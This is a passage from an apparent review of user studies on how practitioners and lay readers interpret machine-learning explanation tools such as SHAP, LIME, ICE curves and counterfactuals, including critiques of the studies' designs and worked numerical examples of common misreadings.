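If most people decided without much help from the charts, it is less surprising that swapping the feature names made no detectable difference to their ratings. In that case, better charts alone might not have changed many decisions.

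The doubters gave more specific reasons. One asked what was happening with the 37- and 38-year-olds, and another asked whether a lender should favour married people over single ones because marital status was the top predictor. Kaur and colleagues illustrate the value of an accurate or partly accurate mental model with a respondent who had only two months of machine-learning experience but worried about the spike between ages 35 and 39. They contrast this person with the respondent with four years' experience who saw no warning signs.

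The example supports the researchers' point less clearly than they suggest. The newcomer thought the spike showed a real boom among one group of people and objected that those people would grow older, but the spike came from ages that the researchers had overwritten. The newcomer was right to be wary, but might have asked for newer data when the existing data needed repair. Two hand-picked respondents also cannot show that mental models matter more than experience, and across the whole survey, more experienced respondents were more cautious.

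### What "importance" is supposed to mean

The beliefs above concern the tool as a whole. In *Characterizing Data Scientists' Mental Models of Local Feature Importance*, Collaris, Weerts and colleagues (2022) asked data scientists what they expect from the importance scores for a single prediction. They compared the answers with what the methods do and found that many of the expectations were wrong.

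Two of the researchers, Dennis Collaris and Hilde Weerts, described the main clash in Cursor's *Data scientists don’t always ask questions persistently enough*, an article on their Eindhoven university's news site. "Feature importance" covers two families of methods. A gradient method changes a feature slightly and measures how much the prediction moves. An ablation method removes the feature, for example by replacing a person's age of 25 with every other possible age, and measures how much the prediction changes on average. The gradient score shows what would happen if the person were a little older, while the ablation score shows that being 25 matters to this prediction but not what a different age would do.

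SHAP is closer to the ablation family because it fills in unknown features with other people's values. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), another popular method, is closer to the gradient family. It fits a simple linear model to predictions for cases near the one in question and reports the weights, which are approximate slopes. *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (Collaris, Liang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the difference using properties from the 2022 paper. LIME scores are actionable, meaning that a small change to an important feature will change the output, but a reader cannot work out the prediction from them. SHAP scores are additive, meaning that they split a prediction into one share per feature, but they are not always actionable.

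The two kinds of score differ widely even for the earlier linear model, where each year of age adds 0.05 to the log-odds and the average age is 38.

| Person's age | Gradient score for age | SHAP value for age |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | +0.05 | −0.65 |
| 38 | +0.05 | 0 |
| 50 | +0.05 | +0.60 |

Every number in the table is correct, because only the SHAP value compares the person with the average. Some of the data scientists expected importance to combine the two, though Collaris calls them totally incompatible. A reader with that expectation would think the −0.65 means the 25-year-old's chances will fall with age, when in this model they can only rise.

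Weerts blames convenience for some of the confusion. The methods come in attractive, widely used Python packages, so data scientists import them and assume the output is right if it looks logical. If it looks illogical, they search for an obscure reason or attribute it to the model's complexity. Her account closely matches the beliefs about popularity and confirmation in the 2020 study, but it is a researcher's impression, not a count of what the participants said. According to Cursor, even some people who research explanation methods think the two families are the same.

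### When two methods disagree

A practitioner who runs both SHAP and LIME on one prediction will often get two different charts. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports what 25 data scientists would count as a disagreement between two explanations. They typically named a difference in the top features, the order of the features, or the direction of their contributions (mentioned by 19 of the 25). They did not judge disagreement by the sizes of the scores, and all but one said that scores from different methods are not directly comparable, since LIME reports the weights of a linear model and SHAP reports Shapley values.

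These data scientists seem to have understood more than the 2020 survey suggests. They knew that the two scores differ in kind, but that is easier than explaining either one, and their description of SHAP was slightly off. They said that SHAP values add up to the probability of the predicted class. The values actually add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, and for many models that output is in log-odds.

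If the sizes of the scores are not comparable because the methods measure different things, their signs and rankings are not safely comparable either. For the 25-year-old in the table, one method gives age a positive score and the other a negative one, and 19 of the 25 data scientists would have had grounds to call that a disagreement. But both scores are correct answers to different questions, so it would be a mistake to drop either method as unreliable.

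### Explanations between colleagues

The designers' conceptual model mostly describes one person reading one chart. At work, people also share explanations with each other, and some practitioners value explanations mainly for this purpose. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies, whose models performed tasks such as assessing credit risk and predicting patient deaths. Seventeen were data scientists or machine-learning engineers, and the rest included product managers and software engineers.

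Hong and colleagues distinguish three roles (model builders, model breakers and model consumers) and follow them from the first idea for a model to its deployment. They conclude that interpretability work often consists of people in different roles comparing their mental models. Its purpose is often to build trust between those people as well as in the model.

Data scientists at ING described something similar to Baghele. Four of the ten main participants wanted to ask colleagues on the business side whether the explanations made sense. In an earlier interview, another data scientist said importance scores were useful for presenting results because the business side could see that a feature mattered and agree that it should.

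Asking a colleague who knows the subject can be an excellent check. A credit specialist might see at once that nothing special happens to borrowers after 78 months. But the same conversation can spread a mistake. In the 2020 survey, respondents who had built a story around the charts used both when explaining how they would persuade a customer. A customer who hears a sensible story and sees a professional-looking chart is less able to object than the data scientist was.

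Some practitioners also wanted a back-and-forth with the software. The SHAP user who asked about calipers compared exploring the charts to communication with a goal, and wondered whether the tool could follow up after the user made a judgement. Fred Hohman and colleagues had already built a tool along these lines, Gamut, which let data scientists explore a GAM interactively. Hohman's 2020 thesis, *Interactive Scalable Interfaces for Machine Learning Interpretability*, describes deploying it at Microsoft Research as a design probe, a working prototype for studying how people go about a task. Kaur and colleagues cite the 2019 Gamut study as confirmation that interactivity is important to data scientists' understanding and satisfaction.

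### Do the beliefs persist?

The later studies by Baghele and by Naqvi and colleagues put other data scientists in front of similar charts.

| Belief or behaviour in 2020 | ING, 2021 (10 people) | Novices and experts, 2026 (23 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Chart as proof | Weak signs, in 3 people | Common among novices |
| Tool as confirmation | 4 people reasoned from intuition | Experts used SHAP to check their own hypotheses |
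| Popularity as a reason for trust | Nobody | Not among the reported themes |
| Giving up on unexplained scores | 5 cases of "disuse", in a different sense | Common among experts |
| Belief in impossible abilities | Not apparent | Not among the reported themes |

The novices in 2026 still took SHAP as the ground truth and seldom checked it against anything else. One remembered a SHAP chart as showing that men were more likely than women to survive the sinking of the Titanic, and found that an individual prediction fitted this pattern. Another novice read the charts as showing the opposite, which is what really happened. The first novice had apparently remembered the chart backwards and then took a second chart as confirmation.

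Experts were more likely to give up on SHAP. Most of those who could not work out how it calculated its values ignored it and wrote their own code, much as the sceptical SHAP user had been inclined to do six years earlier. Several also blamed SHAP for oddities that came from the data or the model, and only two identified the right source. In the 2020 survey, by contrast, when the researchers scrambled the charts, participants lost confidence in the model but not in the explanations. In both studies people struggled to tell whether the model or the explanation was at fault.

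The ING and 2020 findings are more alike than they appear from the terms "disuse" and "misuse". Baghele found little misuse and a good deal of disuse at ING, but counted as disuse any case where a participant noticed a problem and did not pursue it. One GAM user at ING said the age-of-credit chart made sense, called its jump interesting, asked why it happened, and then gave 7 for both confidence ratings. The GAM user in 2020 did almost exactly the same with the spike at age 38, and Kaur and colleagues called that misuse.

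The difference on abilities the tools lacked looks more genuine. Baghele gave participants a list of 11 abilities, six of which the tools had, and participants chose those six most often. A list is easier than an open question because people only have to recognise the answer, but Kaur and colleagues also used a list and still report expectations beyond what the tools could do. The bank's data scientists may have known the tools better, or have been more used to having their models questioned.

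### How far the themes generalise

All eleven people in the 2020 contextual inquiry worked for one large technology company, and the survey recruited partly through the same kind of internal mailing list. A theme such as trust in popular public software could easily come from one company's habits. Hong and colleagues covered far more companies, but they started recruiting among their own acquaintances and invited people who already had experience with interpretability or had to communicate their models' results. Participants in the 2026 study were 21 to 30 years old, so even its experts were early in their careers.

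A single participant could express more than one theme. The SHAP user who praised the test of means also said that a publicly available tool must be doing something right. With eleven participants, a few talkative ones can supply most of the quotations.

For these reasons, the studies are good evidence that the beliefs exist but poor evidence of how common they are. The popularity theme did not appear at ING, for example, but the sample there was small. If one data scientist in ten trusted tools for their popularity, a random group of ten would include no such person about 35% of the time. If three in ten did, that would happen only about 3% of the time. Baghele's result is therefore evidence against a very widespread belief but is compatible with a minority one, and it is weaker still if some people held the belief and did not mention it.

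Themes that recur across companies, countries and years deserve more confidence than the others. In both the 2020 and 2026 studies, which used different datasets and recruitment methods, participants took charts at face value and gave up on scores they could not explain. The evidence that practitioners believed a tool could check for social bias comes only from the 2020 survey.

The short sessions may exaggerate how readily people accept a chart. Most lasted about an hour, and Baghele points out that data scientists normally spend days or weeks getting to know a dataset and debugging a model. Someone who says that a spike "makes sense" in a research session might look into it on the second day of a real project. Kaur and colleagues also concede that following people for longer might reveal different behaviour.

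## Do explanation charts help practitioners judge a model correctly?

In the most direct test so far, explanation charts did not help. In an experiment published in 2024, Kaur and colleagues asked 119 practitioners five questions about a model that predicts income. People without an interpretability tool got 59.2% of the answers right, while the groups with a tool got between 40.9% and 44.2%. The 2020 survey had no comparison group, so nobody could tell whether practitioners would have done better or worse without the charts.

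The gap is large, but its cause is uncertain. The people without a tool could still get explanations by asking for them or writing code, and the people with tools scored about as well as they would have by guessing.

### Five groups, five questions

Kaur and colleagues registered ten hypotheses and their main analyses before collecting data. They recruited through social media, messaging platforms and mailing lists, and accepted people who rated their machine-learning experience at least 2 on a scale from 0 to 7. On average, participants rated their experience 4.5 and had practised machine learning for a little over three years. Each participant worked in one of five conditions.

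| Group | People | Model | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 25 | XGBoost | None on display, but hints led to some |
| GAM charts | 24 | Explainable Boosting Machine | Static charts |
| SHAP charts | 25 | LightGBM | Static charts |
| Explanation Dashboard (Microsoft) | 22 | Explainable Boosting Machine | Interactive charts |
| What-If Tool (Google) | 23 | LightGBM | Interactive charts with SHAP values |

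XGBoost, like LightGBM, combines many decision trees. The two interactive tools let a user filter the data, change one person's features to see the new prediction, and look for counterfactuals.

Everyone had an online notebook with the census data and a trained model, and answered the questions in a separate survey. The data contained two of the flaws from the 2020 study, the overwritten ages and the duplicate education feature. The questions were:

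- Which feature would you remove if you had to remove one?
- Which range of ages is most likely to have a high income?
- What did the model predict for this person, and why?
- Why did the model get this other person wrong?
- Which change to this person's features would turn a low-income prediction into a high one?

Kaur and colleagues wrote five answer options for each question, one of each type in the table below. The examples come from the third question, in which the tool groups saw a local explanation chart with the prediction cropped out.

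| Type of option | Example |
|---|---|
| Correct | High income, because the positive contributions outweigh the negative ones |
| Correct and plausible | High income, because this person's values are ones that raise income in the feature plots |
| Wrong, but suggested by the chart | Low income, because the intercept has a large negative influence |
| Wrong, but suggested by common sense | Low income, because the person has never married |
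| Plainly wrong | Low income, because the negative contributions outweigh the positive ones |

The intercept is the model's fixed starting value. A reader who notices its large negative bar but does not add up the others will choose the third option. Both types of correct option earned the point.

| | No tool | GAM charts | SHAP charts | Explanation Dashboard | What-If Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
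| Correct answers | 59.2% | 44.2% | 42.4% | 40.9% | 41.7% |
| Minutes on the questions | 19.7 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Mental effort (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Hints opened (of 5) | 3.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 |

Each of the four tool groups was significantly less accurate and significantly faster than the group without a tool, and the tool groups did not differ significantly from each other on either measure. Kaur and colleagues summarise the loss as "17% less accurate", meaning 17 percentage points. People with tools gave more than a quarter fewer correct answers, getting about two of the five questions right instead of about three.

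### Bounded rationality and satisficing

Kaur and colleagues explain the result with bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's idea that people reason within limits on their time, information and mental capacity. Because nobody can weigh every option, people often satisfice, or settle for one that seems good enough. Someone ordering food through an app, for example, may pick a highly rated dish without reading the whole menu, and will usually get a good meal. Satisficing does harm only when the shortcut is unreliable, as when someone relies on the longest bar in a chart because it is easy to find, even though the model's prediction depends on the sum of all the bars.

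On this account, the charts hurt accuracy because they remove work. A practitioner without a tool has to decide what to compute, find the code and check whether the output makes sense, and will probably notice things along the way. A finished chart gives them a plausible answer before they do any of this. The group without a tool did read documentation and write their own code far more often. They were also less confident in their answers and less willing to see the data and model used in practice. People with static charts found them easy to use, and some said the output matched what "common sense would suggest".

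The low times and effort ratings for static charts fit this account well. They don't prove it, since people who understood the charts at once would also have finished quickly and reported little effort, though they would have scored better.

### Why interactive dashboards did not help

Users of the interactive tools spent as little time as users of static charts, reported much more effort and were no more accurate. Kaur and colleagues had expected that people who could explore would spend more time, feel less strain and give more accurate answers.

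The participants' comments suggest why. One What-If Tool user found the interface "extremely burdensome to navigate" because of all its colours, words and toggles. Others could not connect information in one part of the tool to information in another, or saw the same information in several forms without knowing how to interpret any of them. Some gave up exploring and used the tool only to confirm what they already assumed. Kaur and colleagues call this "surviving". These users fall back on shortcuts because the tool is exhausting, whereas users of static charts do so because the charts seem easy.

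*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026), a small comparison of two interfaces for a medical model, found a similar difficulty. Five people used a dashboard to look for the most important feature for one patient. All five gave the most important feature for patients overall, though two pointed out that the question could mean either. The dashboard had both global and local explanations, so users had to work out which one they needed and how to read it.

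These results are evidence against particular dashboards more than against interactivity. The groups in the 2024 experiment had 22 and 23 people, who spent a few minutes answering the questions with complicated software. Someone who used the same dashboard every week would already know the interface. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, studied how people look for bugs in image-recognition models and concluded that they need interactive interfaces that also guide them. The dashboards in the 2024 experiment offered many controls but little guidance on which question to ask next. Kaur and colleagues similarly suggest that designers help users form questions and combine interactive features with writing code.

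### How much does the experiment's design explain?

The group without a tool could still get explanations. Their notebook included code for global importance scores and for the values behind a feature plot, and a link to software for explaining single predictions. The hint for the question about one person's prediction contained the local explanation chart. People in this group opened three of the five hints on average. The experiment therefore compares charts that people received automatically with explanations that they had to request or build. It supports the claim that ready-made charts make people less careful, but it cannot show that practitioners are better off with no explanations.

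This also inflates the difference in time, because people who have to find and run code will take longer even if they think no harder about the answers. Times in the group without a tool had a mean of 19.7 minutes and a standard deviation of 17.3, so a few very slow participants may account for much of the average. The published figures for time are also inconsistent, since the means and standard deviations imply a test statistic of about 17 but the paper reports 4.15. The figures for accuracy and effort do agree with their test statistics. The tool groups were clearly faster, but "five times less" is only a rough estimate.

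A more serious problem concerns the accuracy scores. Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so a person choosing at random would score 40% on average. All four tool groups scored within about four points of that. Even taken together, their 199 correct answers out of 470 (42.3%) are statistically indistinguishable from guessing. One can work out the full pattern of answers from the published counts and accuracy scores:

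| Type of answer chosen | No tool | GAM charts | SHAP charts | Explanation Dashboard | What-If Tool | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 55% | 33% | 26% | 25% | 18% | 20% |
| Correct and plausible | 4% | 12% | 17% | 16% | 23% | 20% |
| Wrong but plausible (two options) | 35% | 46% | 38% | 45% | 42% | 40% |
| Plainly wrong | 6% | 10% | 19% | 15% | 17% | 20% |

In the tool groups, 60% of answers were plausible, compared with 39% in the group without a tool. Kaur and colleagues treat this as a sign of satisficing. But three of the five options were plausible, so random guessing would also produce 60%. The What-If Tool users' answers look very much like guesses. The GAM users clearly did better than guessing, since they chose plainly wrong options only half as often as a guesser would, but they were still drawn to plausible wrong answers.

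Kaur and colleagues point out that satisficers, in Simon's sense, do not choose at random. But some participants may simply have clicked through the survey, which paid 25 dollars for finishing, regardless of how many answers were right. The average Explanation Dashboard user spent 3.3 minutes on five questions, or about 40 seconds on each. People with a real project at stake might work harder. But the group without a tool had the same incentive and still did better, so low pay alone cannot explain the difference between the groups.

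The design of the answer options explains at most part of why the groups with a tool did worse than the group without one. In every question, one wrong option matched what the chart made most obvious, so it could mislead only people who had seen the chart. The tool groups gave about 17 percentage points more wrong answers. Only 7 of those points came from the two tempting wrong options combined, one suggested by the chart and the other by common sense, though the chart's option may have gained more than 7 if the common-sense option lost some. The other 10 points came from the plainly wrong option, which nobody had designed to match a chart.

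The groups used three different models. Kaur and colleagues report that the outputs of LightGBM matched those of XGBoost, so the comparison between SHAP charts and no tool is fairly reliable. The Explainable Boosting Machine is a different type of model, but its users did about as badly as the LightGBM users, so the choice of model probably didn't cause the gap.

### Charts with a fairer comparison

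A cleaner test shows the same person the same kind of case with and without an explanation. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) did this with 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, who made 3,735 case reviews across five datasets. The study compared no explanation with eight ways of computing Shapley values, which differ in how they fill in missing features. Participants decided whether each case was risky, and the screen layout stayed the same throughout.

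None of the eight versions reliably changed accuracy. The odds of a correct decision with an explanation were 0.76 to 1.19 times the odds without one, and all of these differences could be due to chance. But three versions raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about half. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output.

This makes it less likely that explanation charts generally lower accuracy by 17 points, but it does not rule out a modest benefit. For the version that fills in missing features with zeros, the data are compatible with odds of a correct judgment up to about 1.5 times as high, which would take an analyst from 70% correct to 78%. The tasks also differed, since the fraud analysts judged cases and the practitioners in the 2024 experiment judged a model. In both studies, people with explanations were more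 confident without being more accurate.

Studies without a comparison group can produce much more favorable results. *Explaining AI Without Code* tested explanations in DashAI, a program for building machine-learning models without writing code. Ten novices and ten experts produced and interpreted a SHAP explanation, a partial dependence plot and a chart showing how much accuracy drops when a feature's values are shuffled. Between 80% and 100% of participants completed each task, and SHAP was the hardest. Participants rated the explanations useful and accurate, though the experts were more critical of missing detail.

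The success rates show that people could operate the software and produce some interpretation, but the researchers planted no faults in the model, so they did not test whether people could find one. The paper also concludes that explanations improved participants' confidence and their sense that the system was predictable, but nobody used DashAI without explanations for comparison. High ratings for accuracy are particularly weak evidence, because in the 2024 experiment, people who rated their tool as more usable put in less effort and opened fewer hints.

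### Does an accurate mental model lead to better decisions?

In the 2024 experiment, practitioners with more accurate mental models of the tools satisficed as much as anyone else, but were somewhat less likely to choose the wrong answer suggested by the chart. The correlation was −0.27, so mental models accounted for about 7% of the variation in such answers. This gives only weak support to the idea that practitioners do badly because they misunderstand the tools. Hours of experience with interpretability tools had a similarly small benefit. Experience can also replace one shortcut with another. One participant who relied on it reported guessing how features would be related from having seen similar datasets.

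The experiment's measure of mental models is weak. From a list of abilities taken from the 2020 survey, such as explaining single predictions or finding counterfactuals, participants ticked the ones they thought their tool had. A person could get the whole list right and still mistake a SHAP value for a probability. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people who understand what the scores mean make better judgements.

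A more encouraging result is that people who gave more correct answers were also more cautious.

| Rating | Correlation with correct answers |
|---|---|
| Suspicion that the data contained errors | 0.30 |
| Willingness to use the data and model in practice | −0.28 |
| Confidence in the tool or notebook | −0.28 |
| Confidence in one's own answers | −0.25 |

This matches the 2020 survey, where people who read the charts more accurately were less willing to deploy the model. But confidence rose with accuracy in 2020 and fell with it in 2024, perhaps because the questions were different. In 2020 people could read the answers directly off a chart, and those who did so correctly had good reason to feel sure. In 2024 people had to reason about the model, and those who reasoned well may have been the ones who saw how much was uncertain.

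Neither study shows that understanding makes practitioners more careful, because neither trained some people to read the charts and then compared their decisions with those of untrained people. The 2024 correlations also combine all five groups. The group without a tool was both more accurate and more cautious than the others, which could produce part of these correlations even if accuracy and caution were unrelated within each group.

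Both studies also used only flawed models, so someone who distrusted every model would have seemed to judge well. To separate good judgement from general suspicion, researchers need to include a sound model and see whether people who understand the charts approve it. Researchers could test more strictly by measuring what practitioners do next. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) describes debugging as a decision whose value is the performance of the repaired model on new data. By that standard, noticing the spike at age 38 is useful only if it leads the practitioner to correct the ages.

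### When have explanations helped people find faults?

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, give a theoretical reason why finding faults is so hard. Let $f(x)$ be the true answer for a case $x$ and $g(x)$ the model's prediction. The model is wrong wherever

$$f(x) \neq g(x)$$

An explanation is computed from $g$, so it can help a person predict what the model will do. To find where the model is wrong, the person also needs some outside knowledge of $f$, which Chen and colleagues call human intuition. For example, a reader can recognize the spike at age 38 as an error only if they know that incomes don't jump at 38 and fall back at 39, or that someone filled in missing ages.

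Intuition can also mislead people when they judge a model. Chen and colleagues found in their own experiments that people agreed with the model more often when its explanation matched their intuitions. In the 2020 survey, one respondent approved of the model's predictions for widowed people because of an intuition about inheritance.

Knowing which fault to look for is more useful. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image models to rely on a spurious signal, such as a tag in the picture unrelated to its subject. They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned only some participants about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

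| Explanation | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Heat map of important pixels | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People rejected the faulty model only when they had both a warning and concept scores. The scores come from TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a prediction depends on a user-defined concept, such as the tag. Participants who had the warning could look up the score for the suspected signal directly, whereas with a heat map they had to decide for themselves whether a highlighted patch was a problem. A warning without concept scores or a heat map left the faulty model's rating at 4.

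Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works when the user does not know what to look for, but their participants' ratings are slightly more favorable to explanations. Without a warning, people who saw heat maps or concept scores rated the faulty model at 3 and the sound one at 4, while people without explanations gave both a 4. However, a rating of 3 is neutral and would not stop a deployment. The successful combination also requires someone to suspect the fault and define it as a concept. In separate computational tests, the concept scores did poorly at detecting a blurred background even when the researchers knew about it.

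An earlier experiment suggests that people may not use explanations much even when they are looking for faults. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), 54 people tried to identify defective models using scores for each part of an image. According to a peer review published by the NeurIPS conference, the participants relied mainly on whether the predictions were wrong and paid less attention to whether the explanations looked strange. This is sensible when the errors are visible, but it fails with the altered census data. A model trained on the overwritten ages can predict other overwritten records correctly, so a practitioner who checks only its predictions on similar data will have no reason to suspect the spike.

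## What do readers infer that an explanation does not say?

People often read an explanation correctly and then draw a conclusion that it cannot support. Someone who sees a large negative SHAP value for their payment record may rightly conclude that the record lowered the model's prediction, then wrongly conclude that the chart shows how much a better record would help. Only the first conclusion is within the explanation's scope, meaning that a reader can draw it from the explanation alone. Most of the evidence on such errors comes from participants without training in machine learning.

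### Good readers of a chart often miss its limits

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested 200 people, most of them lay participants, on four types of explanation: feature importance scores, counterfactuals, a decision surface (a map with one feature on each axis and colours for the model's predictions), and a description of the model's architecture (its internal structure). For each type, participants judged one statement that the explanation settled and one that it left open, for which the right answer was that it was impossible to tell.

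| Explanation | Correct on the settled statement | Correct on the open statement |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Model architecture | 50% | about 27% |

The three approximate figures are estimated from the study's regression coefficients. All three types did significantly worse than counterfactuals on the open statements.

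The paper's title refers to the first two rows. People read decision surfaces and importance scores best, but were especially bad at recognising what these explanations could not show. People may read more into an explanation when it is easy to follow.

But confusion could also produce this pattern, because a confused participant who answers "cannot tell" to everything gets the settled statement wrong and the open one right. If counterfactuals and architecture descriptions confused more people, that alone would lower their scores in the first column and raise them in the second. Each explanation had only one statement of each kind, so the ranking also depends heavily on how hard each statement was. These problems less easily explain the low scores in the second column, where, for every type of explanation, between about 60% and 80% of participants failed to recognise that it left the statement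 open.

*Explanation Navigator* found the same gap in its online experiment. People who had only a chart and a short note recognised 29% of the questions that a SHAP chart cannot answer and 16% of those that ICE curves cannot answer.

In the 2023 study, confidence was a reasonable guide to accuracy on the settled statements. On the open ones, however, people who answered wrongly were more confident than people who answered correctly. This may be partly because the correct answer, "cannot tell", sounds like an admission of doubt. Still, readers who infer more than a chart shows are unlikely to notice it by feeling unsure.

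### What nine people assumed

Three of the same researchers, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, then interviewed nine lay participants to find out how people arrive at such answers. The participants, who had all applied for a credit card before, looked at the case of "Alex", who needed a score of 50 out of 100 to get the higher credit limit he wanted. A small neural network had given him 31, based on six features such as his on-time payment rate and the share of his available credit he had already used.

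Participants saw a SHAP bar chart, a counterfactual explanation and a set of ICE curves, one at a time. They had two minutes to study each and then answered four questions using that explanation alone:

- Which three features had the biggest impact on Alex's score?
- Did the current value of a given feature raise or lower his score?
- If that value increased, would the score go up or down?
- What could Alex change to get a score of 50?

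Readers can answer only the first two of the four questions from the SHAP chart, only the last from the counterfactual, and only the last two from the ICE curves. Participants generally answered correctly when the explanation contained the information they needed. When it didn't, they rarely concluded that the information was missing. Instead, they made an assumption about how the explanation worked and based their answer on it.

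| Explanation | What they wanted to know | What they assumed | People (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | Effect of increasing a feature | The sign and size of its score show what a change would do | 4 |
| SHAP chart | What to change | The signs show which way to move each feature | 3 |
| Counterfactual | Most important features | The features in the smallest set of changes matter most | 7 |
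| Counterfactual | Effect of the current value | A feature that has to increase must have lowered the score | 4 |
| Counterfactual | Effect of increasing a feature | The effect continues in the same direction | 1 |
| ICE curves | Most important features | A steep or striking curve means an important feature | 9 |
| ICE curves | Effect of the current value | The curve's height at that value shows its contribution | 6 |
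| ICE curves | Other applicants | The same trends apply to everyone | 9 |

Several of these assumptions would be correct for a simpler model. In an additive model, the trends in one applicant's ICE curves would apply to everyone, but in a neural network they may not.

Readers are wrong to infer that a feature is important because its curve is steep, even in an additive model. One participant reasoned that on-time payment rate had the steepest curve "so it affected the current result the most". A steep curve shows that the score would change a lot if the payment rate changed. But if Alex's payment rate is close to average, it may explain little of the difference between his score and other people's. Steepness also depends on the scale of the horizontal axis, and there is no natural way to compare a percentage of payments with a number of months.

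Counterfactuals mislead people about importance for a different reason. The software looks for the smallest change that would reverse the decision. Suppose an applicant needs a score of 50 but has 48, having lost 20 points to a poor payment record and 3 to high credit use. Paying off a little debt would recover the 2 missing points, so the counterfactual would mention credit use and omit the payment record, which lowered the score far more.

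The researchers classed what to change as a question ICE curves can answer, but participants' reasoning about it was also unreliable. All nine assumed they could add the effects shown on several curves. Each curve holds the other features fixed, so adding works only if the features do not interact. For example, a model might award 20 points only to applicants who both pay on time and use little credit. For someone who does neither, both curves would be flat, so a reader who added them would expect no gain from making both changes, when the actual gain would be 20 points.

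People may make such assumptions less readily than the interviews suggest. The interviewers asked the same four questions about every chart, which implied that every chart contained the answers, and a participant may have preferred guessing to giving no answer. But some participants defended their assumptions later, with the right chart in front of them, so those assumptions were more than guesses to satisfy an interviewer.

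### Why a negative score is not advice

Participants most often misread the SHAP chart by treating the scores as advice. Five of the nine did this for at least one of the two questions about change. One noted that three features had contributed negatively and concluded that "their values were low and we need to increase them". Increasing the on-time payment rate would probably help, but a high share of credit used can also get a negative score, and using even more credit would be unlikely to help.

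A model with a single feature shows that the sign cannot settle the matter. Let the output be

$$f(x) = -(x-3)^2$$

and let $x$ be equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The outputs are −4, −1, 0, −1 and −4, with an average of −2. With only one feature, the SHAP value is simply the output minus this average.

| $x$ | Output | SHAP value | How to increase the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −2 | Raise $x$ |
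| 2 | −1 | +1 | Raise $x$ |
| 3 | 0 | +2 | Already at the maximum |
| 4 | −1 | +1 | Lower $x$ |
| 5 | −4 | −2 | Lower $x$ |

People with $x = 1$ and $x = 5$ get the same SHAP value of −2 but need opposite advice. If the person at 5 follows the participant's rule and moves up to 6, the output falls from −4 to −9. Positive SHAP values can mislead too. A person at 2 has a value of +1 and might decide to leave $x$ alone, although raising it to 3 would increase the output further.

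The person at 2 is also a counterexample to one of the assumptions about counterfactuals. This person has to raise $x$ to reach an output of 0, even though the current value of $x$ contributed positively.

The SHAP values in this example are exact, and no other features are involved, so a better calculation would not help. The right advice depends on the model's outputs at neighbouring values, which a SHAP value does not include. An ICE curve for this model would be an upside-down U, and a reader could see at once whether to raise or lower the feature.

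Curves like this can occur in practice. One participant described Alex's number of loans as "at the peak of the curve", so the network in the study may have treated some number of loans as better than either more or fewer.

People's background knowledge may hide the error of reading a score as advice. Most people know that lenders prefer borrowers who pay on time, so a reader who takes a negative score as advice to pay on time will be right, and may credit the chart. The habit becomes risky when the feature is unfamiliar or the model has learned something unexpected.

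### Leaky explanations

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi call these "leaky explanations", after leaky abstractions in software. An abstraction lets programmers use something without knowing how it works inside, and it leaks when they need to know. An explanation likewise hides how the software computed it, and it leaks when a reader has a question whose answer depends on those hidden details.

Readers can answer some questions from a SHAP chart alone, but others require knowing what its scores mean. A reader can find which feature moved Alex's score the most by comparing the bars. But to recognize that the bars aren't advice, the reader has to know that each SHAP score is a comparison with an average, which the bars don't show.

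The researchers distinguish leakiness from limited scope, inaccurate mental models and cognitive biases. Every explanation has a limited scope, but this does no harm until someone asks a question beyond it. An inaccurate mental model is the belief a reader ends up with, while leakiness describes how the reader may come to hold it. Cognitive biases affect which assumption a reader makes, but the assumption matters only because the chart hides the detail that would correct it.

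The idea is useful because it traces the problem to how well a chart fits the reader's question. A designer who applies it will ask what people want to know from a chart, as well as whether they can read it. But nine interviews can only illustrate the idea, and it would be hard to refute, because almost any wrong conclusion from a chart can be blamed on some detail the reader lacked.

The theory also does not predict which assumption people will make, though the interviews suggest that people often share assumptions. All nine participants judged importance by the shape of the ICE curves, and seven thought a counterfactual listed the most important features. The researchers stopped recruiting after nine because later interviews revealed little new. A designer might therefore discover the main misreadings of a new chart by talking to a handful of users.

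### Why a dashboard with all three explanations did not correct the errors

If people draw wrong conclusions because a chart lacks the information they want, giving them that information should help. In the second stage of the interviews, participants saw a dashboard with all three explanations, which together contained the answers to all four questions. They went through the questions again and said which explanation they were using for each.

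Participants did not reliably revise their answers. Many chose the explanation they found most intuitive and used it for several questions, treating the others as confirmation or ignoring them. Some practitioners did much the same with the dashboards in the 2024 experiment. One participant ranked the features by their ICE curves, saw that the SHAP chart seemed to agree, and concluded that this was a valid way to read ICE curves. The method is wrong, but its ranking will often match the SHAP chart because a feature with a steep curve can push a score further from the average.

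Another participant dismissed the SHAP chart, saying "it doesn't make sense to me what the decrease and increase are for". This person used the ICE curves to answer questions about importance and current effects, even though the SHAP chart contained the information needed for both.

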